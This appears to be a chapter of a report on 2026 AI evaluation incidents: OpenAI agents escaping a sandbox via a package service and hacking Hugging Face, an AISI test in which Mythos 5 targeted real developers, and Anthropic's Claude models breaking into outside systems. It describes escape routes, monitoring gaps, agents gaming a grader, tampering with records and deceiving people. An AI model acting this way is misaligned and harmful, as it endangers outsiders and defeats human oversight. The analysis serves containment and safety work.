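In the running example, an agent has its safeguards off, a hacking exercise to finish and one server from which it can download software. OpenAI used nearly the same arrangement in July 2026, and it failed. All four views of the boundary depend on barriers of this kind. People who draw the line at release assume that an unreleased model can't affect the public, and people who prefer to keep reassessing a system need somewhere safe to do it.

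### The layers of a sandbox

Engineers build a sandbox from several barriers because they expect some of them to fail. The innermost barrier is a container, which gives each agent its own files and programs but uses the same kernel (the core of the operating system) as everything else on the machine. The container stops one agent from reading another's work or deleting the host's files. But if the kernel has a flaw, an agent may be able to take over the whole machine, and the other barriers then have to limit the damage.

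A virtual machine is stronger because it has its own kernel. An agent that takes over the virtual machine still has to defeat the software that separates it from the physical computer. According to The Stack, a technology news site, lightweight virtual machines make escape much harder but not impossible. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that the company's strongest models found ways out of hardened virtual machines when it set them to attack its rebuilt environment. Separating machines also doesn't block connections that the testers allow, such as the internet access in the UK institute's July test.

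Network restrictions protect everyone outside the sandbox by blocking all traffic or allowing it only to approved addresses. Engineers need to enforce them outside the agent's machine, because an agent that takes over the machine can switch off any filter on it. An agent could also get around the restrictions if an approved service forwards its requests to unapproved addresses.

Limits on credentials protect the services that the network rules leave open. An agent with a read-only key to a software library shouldn't be able to change the library, as long as the library checks keys properly. These limits also depend on the network restrictions, because an agent that gets onto the internet can look for other people's keys, and the testers don't control what those keys open.

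Monitoring can reveal that another layer has failed, but it doesn't block anything. It works only if agents can't alter the records and someone who understands the alerts sees them. The last layer is a person with the authority to stop the run. That person relies on the monitors for information and on the technical barriers for enough time to act.

Layers of isolation help most when they fail independently. If an agent has a 1% chance of getting past each of three independent barriers, its chance of getting past all three is one in a million, but if a single flaw opens all three, the chance is still 1%. At OpenAI, a single package service, which fetched and stored software for the agents, weakened three layers. Agents in separate containers all used it, it had an internet connection that they lacked, and until early July many of them logged in to it with the same credential.

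### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, an agent has to break into a target program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The filters that block dangerous hacking were off, as is usual in capability tests, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. Most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and only a few of its staff used. The others used a model that OpenAI also sells, GPT-5.6 Sol, but with reduced safeguards.

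OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without direct internet access, and to install programs only through the package service. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated".

The isolation had begun to fail two months earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both problems around that time, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the notes or understand their significance.

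Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes another missed opportunity. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff decided the run didn't need to stop.

A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the package service and it went down. Responders investigated on 5 July and found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew about, rebuilt it and reported a flaw to its manufacturer. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a different flaw in the rebuilt service and were back on the internet.

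The August report shows weaknesses in both the package service and the design of the sandboxes. The Stack, working from OpenAI's early disclosures, had reported that only the package service was at fault. On 9 July, two agents independently took control of the virtual machine around their containers. One of them then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and it got out through the package service instead.

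OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a new message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's software to run commands on dozens of the company's servers and copy four private code repositories. They went from controlling one part of one system to having administrator-level access across several in less than 13 hours. A person on duty could have stopped them in that time, but a weekly review of the logs would have been too late.

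Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, through its security team and its own AI agents, and on 13 July it shut out the attacking agents that were still active. Much of the attack had already subsided by then, because a large share of these agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably stopped them, but don't know what it was.

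Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its role only after a security alert on 19 July started an investigation. The alert was about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems, where they gained administrator access to a group of research machines that day. Agents had regained internet access 11 days before the alert. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

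### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI had mostly monitored models' written reasoning during training and internal use. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) confirms that "these monitors did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Filters that block hacking would have spoiled the measurement, but a monitor that only watches and reports wouldn't have changed any agent's score.

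OpenAI believes that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company improved the monitors using what it had learned from the incident, so the comparison makes them look better than they are. An alert also might not have stopped the agents. Staff received one on 27 June, worked out roughly what the agents were doing, and let them continue.

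### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with the contents of the main message board, and they interviewed nine of its researchers in some depth. They couldn't run the research model themselves.

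OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. It could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise.

They found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic grader worked. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, because the specified flaw didn't let an attacker into the target program. Within hours, agents had found a way to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. But their reasoning shows that they expected the grader to check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to fool it and thought that data on Hugging Face might help. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so they could have passed by just submitting the flags.

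OpenAI's first statement had described the break-in as an attempt to obtain the test's solutions. The difference matters for containment because testers can protect the places where answers are kept, but it is much harder to predict which companies an agent might attack for clues about a check that doesn't exist.

OpenAI's figures also point to the impossible tasks. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

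The investigators also found that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had altered the record to show a different result from the one its command produced. These were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning was about deceiving the grader rather than people. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. That is hard to reconcile with the altered results in the transcripts the investigators received, unless the monitors read a separate record. Either way, monitors need records that agents can't change.

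Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out how little the investigators covered. Fortune gives the period they examined as 7 to 13 July. The formal period was longer, but nearly all the data came from those days. The investigation left out the agents' first escapes in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreed questions also excluded how well the safeguards worked, how much damage the agents did and whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication and didn't check its claims.

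The investigators acknowledged other weaknesses. They had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. As in METR's company-wide review, some drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by a wish to keep developers willing to invite outsiders in.

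The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did during one week and of the reasoning they wrote down. It provides much less evidence about why the isolation failed, so outsiders depend almost entirely on OpenAI's explanation. That explanation is more believable because it includes several embarrassing details, such as the decision of 27 June, but nobody outside the company has checked it in full.

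### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and initially cut off all outbound network access from the affected research environment. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model. The table compares the layers before and after the incident, using OpenAI's technical report and its August posts.

| Layer | Before the incident | Changes |
|---|---|---|
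| Processes and machines | A container for each run | Virtual machines for all high-risk or untrusted code |
| Network traffic | No direct internet access for these tests, but a shared package service with its own connection | Two independent sets of network controls, and no access to the old package service |
| Credentials | A single login shared by many runs | No shared login for the package service, and fewer permanent privileges |
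| Monitoring | Security alerts, but no monitoring of reasoning in these tests | Monitoring of reasoning whenever a model as capable as Sol uses tools in training or a test, plus traps that reveal intruders |
| Authority to stop | Case-by-case decisions by on-call staff, with earlier warnings known only to some teams | Clearer rules on who must respond, who can stop a run and who can restart it |

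OpenAI removed the shared login in early July, before the break-in, and made the other changes afterwards. It also began building tools to let staff halt every run of a particular test across the company, and a system to end a test automatically if nobody answered an urgent alert. After its own incident, AISI revised how it makes decisions about risk during a test, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber security body.

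OpenAI's changes didn't prevent another escape. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI blamed a gap in its network restrictions and again paused training of its most advanced models. The agent was working on an information-search task, which suggests that companies need strong isolation for more than hacking tests.

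By then OpenAI had also acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which agents under test took unauthorised actions on the internet, some affecting US and Australian government websites. These incidents happened before the company shut down the July agents. Kahn notes that the September escape was the first OpenAI had disclosed since it announced its August improvements.

In October, OpenAI went further and ended internet access for frontier models during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). It now trains and tests them in offline environments. In an exercise, its models attacked these defences too. They escaped from virtual machines and found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. Finding gaps this way is much better than hearing about them from another company, but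 these gaps remained even though OpenAI had been strengthening the environment since July.

By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of models with tools. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the lesson of July was that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still assigns different protections to different stages, with sandboxes for research, close monitoring for internal deployment and defences against misuse for external deployment. It presents these as parts of one system, so if the protections at one stage fail, the company may still have others to rely on.

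### Whether better engineering would be enough

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026), a security engineer, attributes the July incident to ordinary mistakes that OpenAI can fix. He considers it a classic failure of separation, because every supposedly isolated agent could reach a shared component that had network access. Web browsers have faced the same problem for decades because they run code from untrusted websites. Their designers assume that an attacker will eventually break the sandbox, so they add more barriers and monitoring to limit the damage.

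The July evidence largely supports him. OpenAI gave many agents the same login and left them access to a service that could reach the internet. It had monitors that could read the agents' reasoning but didn't run them on these tests. Staff saw warning signs in May, June and early July, and each time the work continued or soon resumed. With more care, OpenAI might have prevented the break-in without any new technology.

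The other explanation is that capable agents will keep finding weaknesses that engineers have missed. After responders repaired the package service, agents found another way through it in about a day. The September escape came after a two-week pause in training, which OpenAI had used partly to attack and strengthen its own defences. Newer models may also be more persistent. In its July post on long-running models, OpenAI wrote that earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox, while the new one often kept looking for a way around them.

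Training can make this worse. OpenAI trained the research model while agents could reach the internet and communicate through the package service. When the company reviewed one of the training runs, it found that the model's attempts to probe its surroundings had become more common and that training had sometimes rewarded them. A leak during training may therefore teach a model to look for leaks in later tests. Better isolation during training should reduce this problem, so the finding supports both explanations to some extent.

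Horatau's comparison with browsers has limits. A malicious web page usually contains an attack prepared in advance. An agent can examine its surroundings and learn from repeated attempts, and thousands of agents can do this at once. If they can communicate, they can all use what one discovers. Keeping agents separate is therefore almost as important as keeping them off the internet.

The two explanations overlap. Horatau expects sandboxes to fail, and the people who think agents will keep finding gaps still want better engineering. The two sides disagree about whether enough independent layers can reduce the risk to a level that outsiders should accept. Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, reports that some security experts doubt network restrictions are enough for the models that are best at hacking, and think these models may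 need a completely separate testing environment.

The July incident is poor evidence of how well a strong sandbox would hold, because so many basic precautions were missing. It mainly shows that a weak one can fail badly. The September escape and the October exercise are more informative, since OpenAI was by then looking for gaps and had strong reason to close them. They make it unlikely that fixing the July mistakes would have been enough, but they leave open whether some sandbox could hold, especially one without a network connection.

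Developers could get better evidence by changing one thing at a time. They could have successive models attack the same environment with the same amount of computing power. If stronger models escaped more often, that would show how quickly a good sandbox goes out of date. They could also keep the model the same, repair each gap it found and repeat the attack. The problem would look like fixable engineering if the number of new gaps fell towards zero and stayed there when a stronger model took over, but not if each new model found a fresh set of gaps.

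What an escape shows also depends on the kind of gap the agent used. Escaping through a connection that a routine security review should have caught is evidence of poor engineering, while getting through several well-built, independent layers using flaws nobody knew about is evidence that agents can find flaws before engineers do. Outside evaluators would need to examine the isolation itself to tell which had happened, and they were not allowed to do that in the July investigation.

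They would also need to know how many runs ended without an escape. If 20,000 similar and independent runs produce no escapes, the chance of an escape is below about 1 in 6,700 per run, with 95% confidence. A company that then launched 100,000 agents under the same conditions could still expect as many as 15 escapes, and in July one agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others.

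## Do tests of dangerous capabilities need the open internet?

In July 2026, OpenAI tried to keep its agents off the internet and failed. That same month, AISI deliberately gave agents internet access to see what they could do with a real attacker's resources. A stronger sandbox would not have prevented the incident that followed. Evaluators now disagree about whether such tests need a live internet connection.

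### The argument for realistic tests

Dan Lahav is the chief executive of Irregular, a company that tests AI models for safety. He argues in Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that testers need to get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario" to measure a model's abilities. A criminal who used a model to attack a company would let it search the web and download programs. If testers withhold that access, the model may fail for lack of what any criminal could give it, and its developer may then release it with too little protection.

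Lahav and others suggest that certain models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, which could include the internet, though he is not asking for every test to go online. His company has some stake in the question because mistakes in its test environments let models onto the internet during some evaluations. It is now working with others in the industry on new standards.

Federico Charosky, who founded the security firm Quorum Cyber, thinks that models are already on the internet during tests, "intentionally or not", and that "the damage is done". That is a good reason to prepare for more incidents, but not to connect more tests to the internet, because each new connection puts more people at risk.

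### The argument for sealing tests off

Technology firms have isolated their sandboxes for a generation so malware samples and unfinished apps can't damage anything outside them. The experts who told Alspach that frontier models may need separate environments want to apply the same practice to AI. OpenAI has since done so, and Anthropic has suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

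The comparison with malware is imperfect. A malware sample carries most of its abilities with it, so an analyst can learn a lot by running it on a sealed machine. An agent's abilities depend partly on what it can look up. But malware mostly does what its author wrote, while nobody can list in advance everything an agent might try. This makes isolation more important for agents.

Sealing a test off from the internet also protects people who never agreed to take part. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a research scientist at the security company SentinelOne, warns in Claims Journal that these models may have victims nobody knows about. If he is right, testers who weigh realism against harm have a poor estimate of the harm.

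### How a sealed test can mislead

A simulated network can have both faults that raise a model's score and faults that lower it, but it can still be hard enough to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes the institute's hardest cyber range so far, the network of a fictional company with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, the two Astra models took control of the company's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

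Some features of the range probably made the scores too high. The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intruder. At a real company, someone might notice an attack that lasted 15 hours. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' defences because it worked badly inside the simulation, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier starting position than AISI intended.

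Other omissions may have made the range harder to attack than a real network. It had no employees for an attacker to deceive and none of the neglected old software that builds up in most organisations. It also had no cloud services, which AISI considers unusual today. Cloud services could make a real network easier or harder to attack, depending on how well the company has set them up.

An internet connection would not have fixed any of this, because the fictional company would still have had no security team and no employees. Lahav's argument is about the attacker's resources, but much of what makes these tests unrealistic is the target. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), published before the recent incidents, Mahmoud Ghanem of AISI criticised capture-the-flag exercises for being too simple and for rarely including defenders who watch for intruders. AISI was already responding by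 improving the simulation, building ranges with more varied systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools.

Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it too little computing power. AISI found that raising the usual caps on computing power changes both the measured capability of agents and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. Testers worried about this could therefore start by letting the model run for longer, which puts no outsiders at risk.

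Open access can also distort scores by giving agents more opportunities to cheat. A week before its own incident, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The case for more access depends on how well the model has already done. A live connection can't improve the score of a model that solves a task in every run, as the Astra models did, but more access might help a model that fails every time, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Even a perfect score may not predict how a model would do on a real company's network, because such networks aren't part of AISI's set of simulations. Barnett and Thiergart explain that testers can make statistical predictions about similar tasks drawn from the same set, but that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another.

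### What happened in the UK test

In a routine exercise in July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems. The agents could use the open internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking. AISI says both choices were common practice in frontier evaluations.

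Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 out-of-scope actions, which their task did not call for and AISI had not authorised. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the most serious ones. While searching online for material related to its task, it found an open-source project, software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The technical report, quoted in a blog post by Willison (2026), suggests that the agent mistakenly thought the project was connected to the challenge.

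The agent tried to get malicious code into the project. It researched the people who maintain the software and invented people to vouch for the change. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run harmful code, and left hidden instructions for other AI coding tools. When a member of the public warned that the proposed code was malware, the agent denied it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent then replaced the code with another harmful version while claiming to have fixed a mistake.

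A maintainer refused the code. Another person, who suspected it was malicious, opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. The episode lasted about a day and a half. One agent also left public offers to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious proposal and declared an incident. AISI ended every run within an hour. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* adds that later that day AISI disabled access to the tested models for all users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI then worked with GitHub, which hosts the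 project's code, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the people it had contacted. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

The agents used a connection that AISI had given them, and none escaped from its sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. The people who stopped the worst outcomes worked outside AISI and did not know they were part of its test. AISI admits that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

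### What ten runs can show

The institute attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 must account for nine of the ten affected runs. The table gives the resulting rates, with 95% confidence intervals that assume the runs were independent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Rate | Compatible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
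| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | Nearly 0% to 15% |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same underlying rate, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence of a difference if the runs had been independent, but some agents reused what others had left online. AISI also traces most of the actions to a single sustained line of activity, which presumably continued across several runs, because the 17 actions by Mythos 5 were spread over nine runs and no single run can contain more than nine of them. If only five of the nine runs had begun independently, a split as uneven as five to one would happen by chance more than a fifth of the time.

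The clean record of the other five models is also hard to interpret. They had about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would get through nine independent runs without incident about one time in eight. As a group they did better than Mythos 5, but each had too few runs to show that it misbehaves less often.

The figures are more useful for planning tests than for ranking models. Even if the true rate for Mythos 5 under these conditions were only 10%, ten independent runs would have a 65% chance of including at least one out-of-scope action. An evaluator who reuses these settings should therefore expect such actions. The figures can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use, where the safeguards are on and the tasks are different. AISI likewise says it can't tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

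### Why AISI thinks it happened

In AISI's account, the agent kept looking for other ways to complete its task when the obvious ones failed. The task was hard, and mistakes by the testers sometimes made it harder. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt made the task appear to require going beyond the intended scope. Agents in the OpenAI incident also had tasks that they could not complete as intended. But impossible tasks can't fully explain this behavior, because it also occurred in some of AISI's runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

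AISI had not told the agents to stay away from real people or explained what they must not do online. It writes that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. It is uncertain whether the agent knew that its targets were real. According to iTnews, the agent reasoned that GitHub was probably "genuinely real" but seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI has since replayed the scenario to investigate this.

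According to the account, AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The same settings had become more dangerous as the models improved. A less capable agent with the same connection might have downloaded a few programs and given up. Nobody was watching the runs live, and AISI noticed the activity through general security monitoring three days after it began.

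Outside experts disagreed about how much to blame the test's design. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had put no network restrictions on the agents. He thought attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" given that the filters were off as well. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, though he thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

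Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, objected to treating the summer's incidents as one kind of failure. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so deliberately. He said the common problem was poor monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." Better isolation would address OpenAI's problem, and careful configuration checks would address accidental connections, but neither would help an evaluator that chooses to connect its tests to the internet.

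Monitoring alone would not have settled whether that decision was sensible. Hobbhahn's defence is reasonable for a test that needs live internet access to answer an important question. But this test compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, and it is hard to see why that required agents to be able to contact strangers.

### Was the run a test or a deployment?

The run's purpose was to test what the agents could do, and nobody was relying on their work. The public also could not buy the models in the configurations AISI used. Someone who thinks deployment begins with public release, or with real work inside a company, would therefore say that AISI had not deployed the models.

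The maintainer might disagree, because the agents sent messages to real people and proposed changes to software that the public uses, as a deployed agent might. People who sort activities by reach would say that the run needed the precautions of a deployment, whatever AISI's purpose was. It had fewer precautions than many products do, because AISI had removed the filters that protect the public and had not replaced them with live monitoring.

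The run is best described as both a test of the models and, for the people they contacted, a deployment without notice or consent. The maintainer had no relationship with AISI, whereas people in Meta's A/B tests have at least chosen to use a Meta product.

AISI says the incident occurred "in a controlled evaluation, not in ordinary use", which is a fair warning not to assume that released products will behave the same way. But AISI mainly controlled the choice of models, tasks and virtual machines. It had little control over what the agents did on the internet, which was the part that affected other people.

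### What AISI had changed by October

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them. It would tighten controls on internet access, monitor evaluations while they ran, and reconsider how it designed the tests and their environments.

The first change reverses AISI's old default, so staff now have to justify internet access for each test. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations and was extending them to its cyber ranges. The planned monitoring would flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen. Test designers should now assume that a capable model may try to act outside its task, and limit in advance how far it could go. AISI also promised extra checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route, which should catch mistakes like July's misleading prompts.

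On 1 October, AISI announced that it had made all three changes and could resume most, though apparently not all, of its evaluation activity. It called this the first phase and said more work remained. Two other commitments in its August report could matter as much as the new controls. AISI was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, and it intended to have METR conduct an independent review, though the two organisations were still discussing its scope.

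AISI says internet access had been standard in its cyber tests, and it found the July activity only because of some unusual traffic. If the audit finds earlier cases, AISI's new controls came later than they should have. Finding none would support AISI's view that the behaviour was new, as long as the old records are detailed enough to show earlier cases.

### Options between a sealed test and the open internet

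Developers can't solve the problem with "a knob of 'on-off'", as Zibi Braniecki, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, puts it in *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026). Evaluators have at least four intermediate options.

| Option | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated internet, with invented sites, accounts and people | Posting, messaging and attempts to deceive people, with no real targets | The variety of the real internet, and possibly the model's belief that it is real |
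| Stored copies of real sites and software | Searching, reading and using standard tools | Recent information, material nobody thought to save, and any interaction |
| Allowlist of live services | Current versions and real responses from a few places | Free exploration, and certainty about what each service allows |
| Supervised access to the live internet | Nearly all of the realism | Speed, and protection from anything the supervisor misses |

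AISI had opened the connection in July partly so that agents could download the tools they needed. Stored copies would have met that need. They would also have prevented the actions that AISI describes in most detail, because an agent can't open an account, propose a change to someone's software or send a message on a saved copy of a website. Testers can fill some of the gaps in the copies by adding the programs and pages that agents looked for and couldn't find.

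AISI's other reason for the connection was to give agents what a capable human attacker would have. Stored copies work less well for this, because real attackers deceive people. A simulated internet would let testers study deception without exposing anyone to it, and AISI has shown that simulations can reveal the kind of behaviour that caused its incident. In September, AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These tests gave AISI useful information about the model's tendencies without involving another maintainer.

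Simulated people are less informative about whether an attack would succeed. In July a real maintainer spotted the malicious code, but a simulated one might have accepted it or rejected it for reasons no human would share. A model may also behave differently if it suspects the internet is fake. These weaknesses matter more for predicting the damage an agent could do than for finding out whether it would try.

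An allowlist works best when a test needs one or two live services whose owners have agreed to take part. An allowlist that included GitHub would be a weak safeguard, because the agent could still contact most of the people it contacted there in July. Testers would also have to block posting and account creation, and the live site might then have little advantage over a stored copy.

Supervised access comes closest to what Lahav wants, but people can't realistically watch every step. If each of AISI's 122 runs had lasted 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a person reading along would have needed nearly 1,900 hours, or about 235 eight-hour days. Automatic monitors would have to do most of the watching. Testers could let agents read freely but block any message, new account or change to someone else's system until a person approved it. In July, a rule like that would have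 given AISI's staff a decision to make before the first fake identity appeared, instead of after three days. The rule would still depend on the monitor recognising which actions affect other people.

The debate about realism includes little measurement of how much a live connection raises scores. Lahav gives no figure in Claims Journal, and AISI designed its July exercise to compare two ranges, so the results can't isolate the effect of internet access. Evaluators could measure that effect by giving the same model the same tasks and computing power, first with no outside material, then with stored copies of such material, and then with a simulated internet. If scores barely rose between these stages, the case for going further would be weak. If they rose sharply, testers would have a reason to try supervised live access on the tasks the model still failed, with the permission of anyone whose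 systems it might reach.

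## Can a model be relied on to stay within a test?

Testers can accidentally leave a connection open in a test they meant to seal off. Until someone notices, outsiders depend on the model's own judgement of what is in scope. In 2026, Anthropic unintentionally found out how well four of its models made that judgement.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began searching their records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Anthropic staff reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic had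 managed to contact had not noticed anything.

In each run, the model had to retrieve a hidden item from a fictional target. The prompt told it that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but didn't say which systems were in scope. But the test environment, built by the testing company Irregular, had a misconfiguration that left the model connected to the open internet.

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7. It couldn't find the hidden item on its assigned target, and then came across a real company with almost the same name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise and attacked it, copying user data and, in at least one run, deleting records.

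Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. All fifteen probably belonged to security companies that scan new software, and the model used what it obtained from one system to get into its owner's database. In the remaining run, an internal research model's target machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. The model then searched for another target and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

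In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the July search had missed. It included a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's testing software kept it from stopping. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

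Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly reassuring, although the July search also relied on an AI agent.

Other developers had similar cases. Meta disclosed in August that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had got into another company's systems during a misconfigured test by an outside evaluator. NBC News reported in September that a Google model had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) cites both cases as evidence that attacks on real targets are not limited to one company's models.

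### How often to expect it

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, the chance of at least one break-in in 10,000 independent runs is 1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^10,000, or about 35%. That is high for tests that were never supposed to touch the outside world, and 10,000 runs is not many for a large developer, since Anthropic's first review covered 14 times as many.

The rate is rough, partly because it is based on a count of only six. Even if the runs had been independent, the data would be compatible with a chance anywhere from 14% to 60%. The rate is also an average over very different conditions. In many of the 141,006 runs, the model probably had no open route to the internet or didn't need one to finish its task. In the UK institute's July test, which left the connection open on purpose, Mythos 5 acted out of scope in about a fifth of its runs. Adding the fourth incident doesn't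 improve the estimate much. It came from a set of runs outside the original 141,006, and dividing seven by all 481 million transcripts would be meaningless, since most of them were not cyber tests.

The runs weren't independent either. Four of the six were runs of one evaluation, and they hit the same company because its name resembled that of the fictional target. If those four count as a single event, there were three events in 141,006 runs, and the chance of at least one in 10,000 runs falls to about 19%. That shouldn't reassure a developer much, because although more testing programmes finish without a failure when failures cluster, a model given a bad test may attack the same outsider every time somebody runs that test.

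### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told the models they had no internet access, so they mistook real systems for parts of the exercise, a mistake it called arguably reasonable. Such exercises often include realistic details, so these details are not clear evidence that a target is real. The company was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

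Six weeks later, Anthropic revised its view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which reported two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to finish a task even when that could do harm. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

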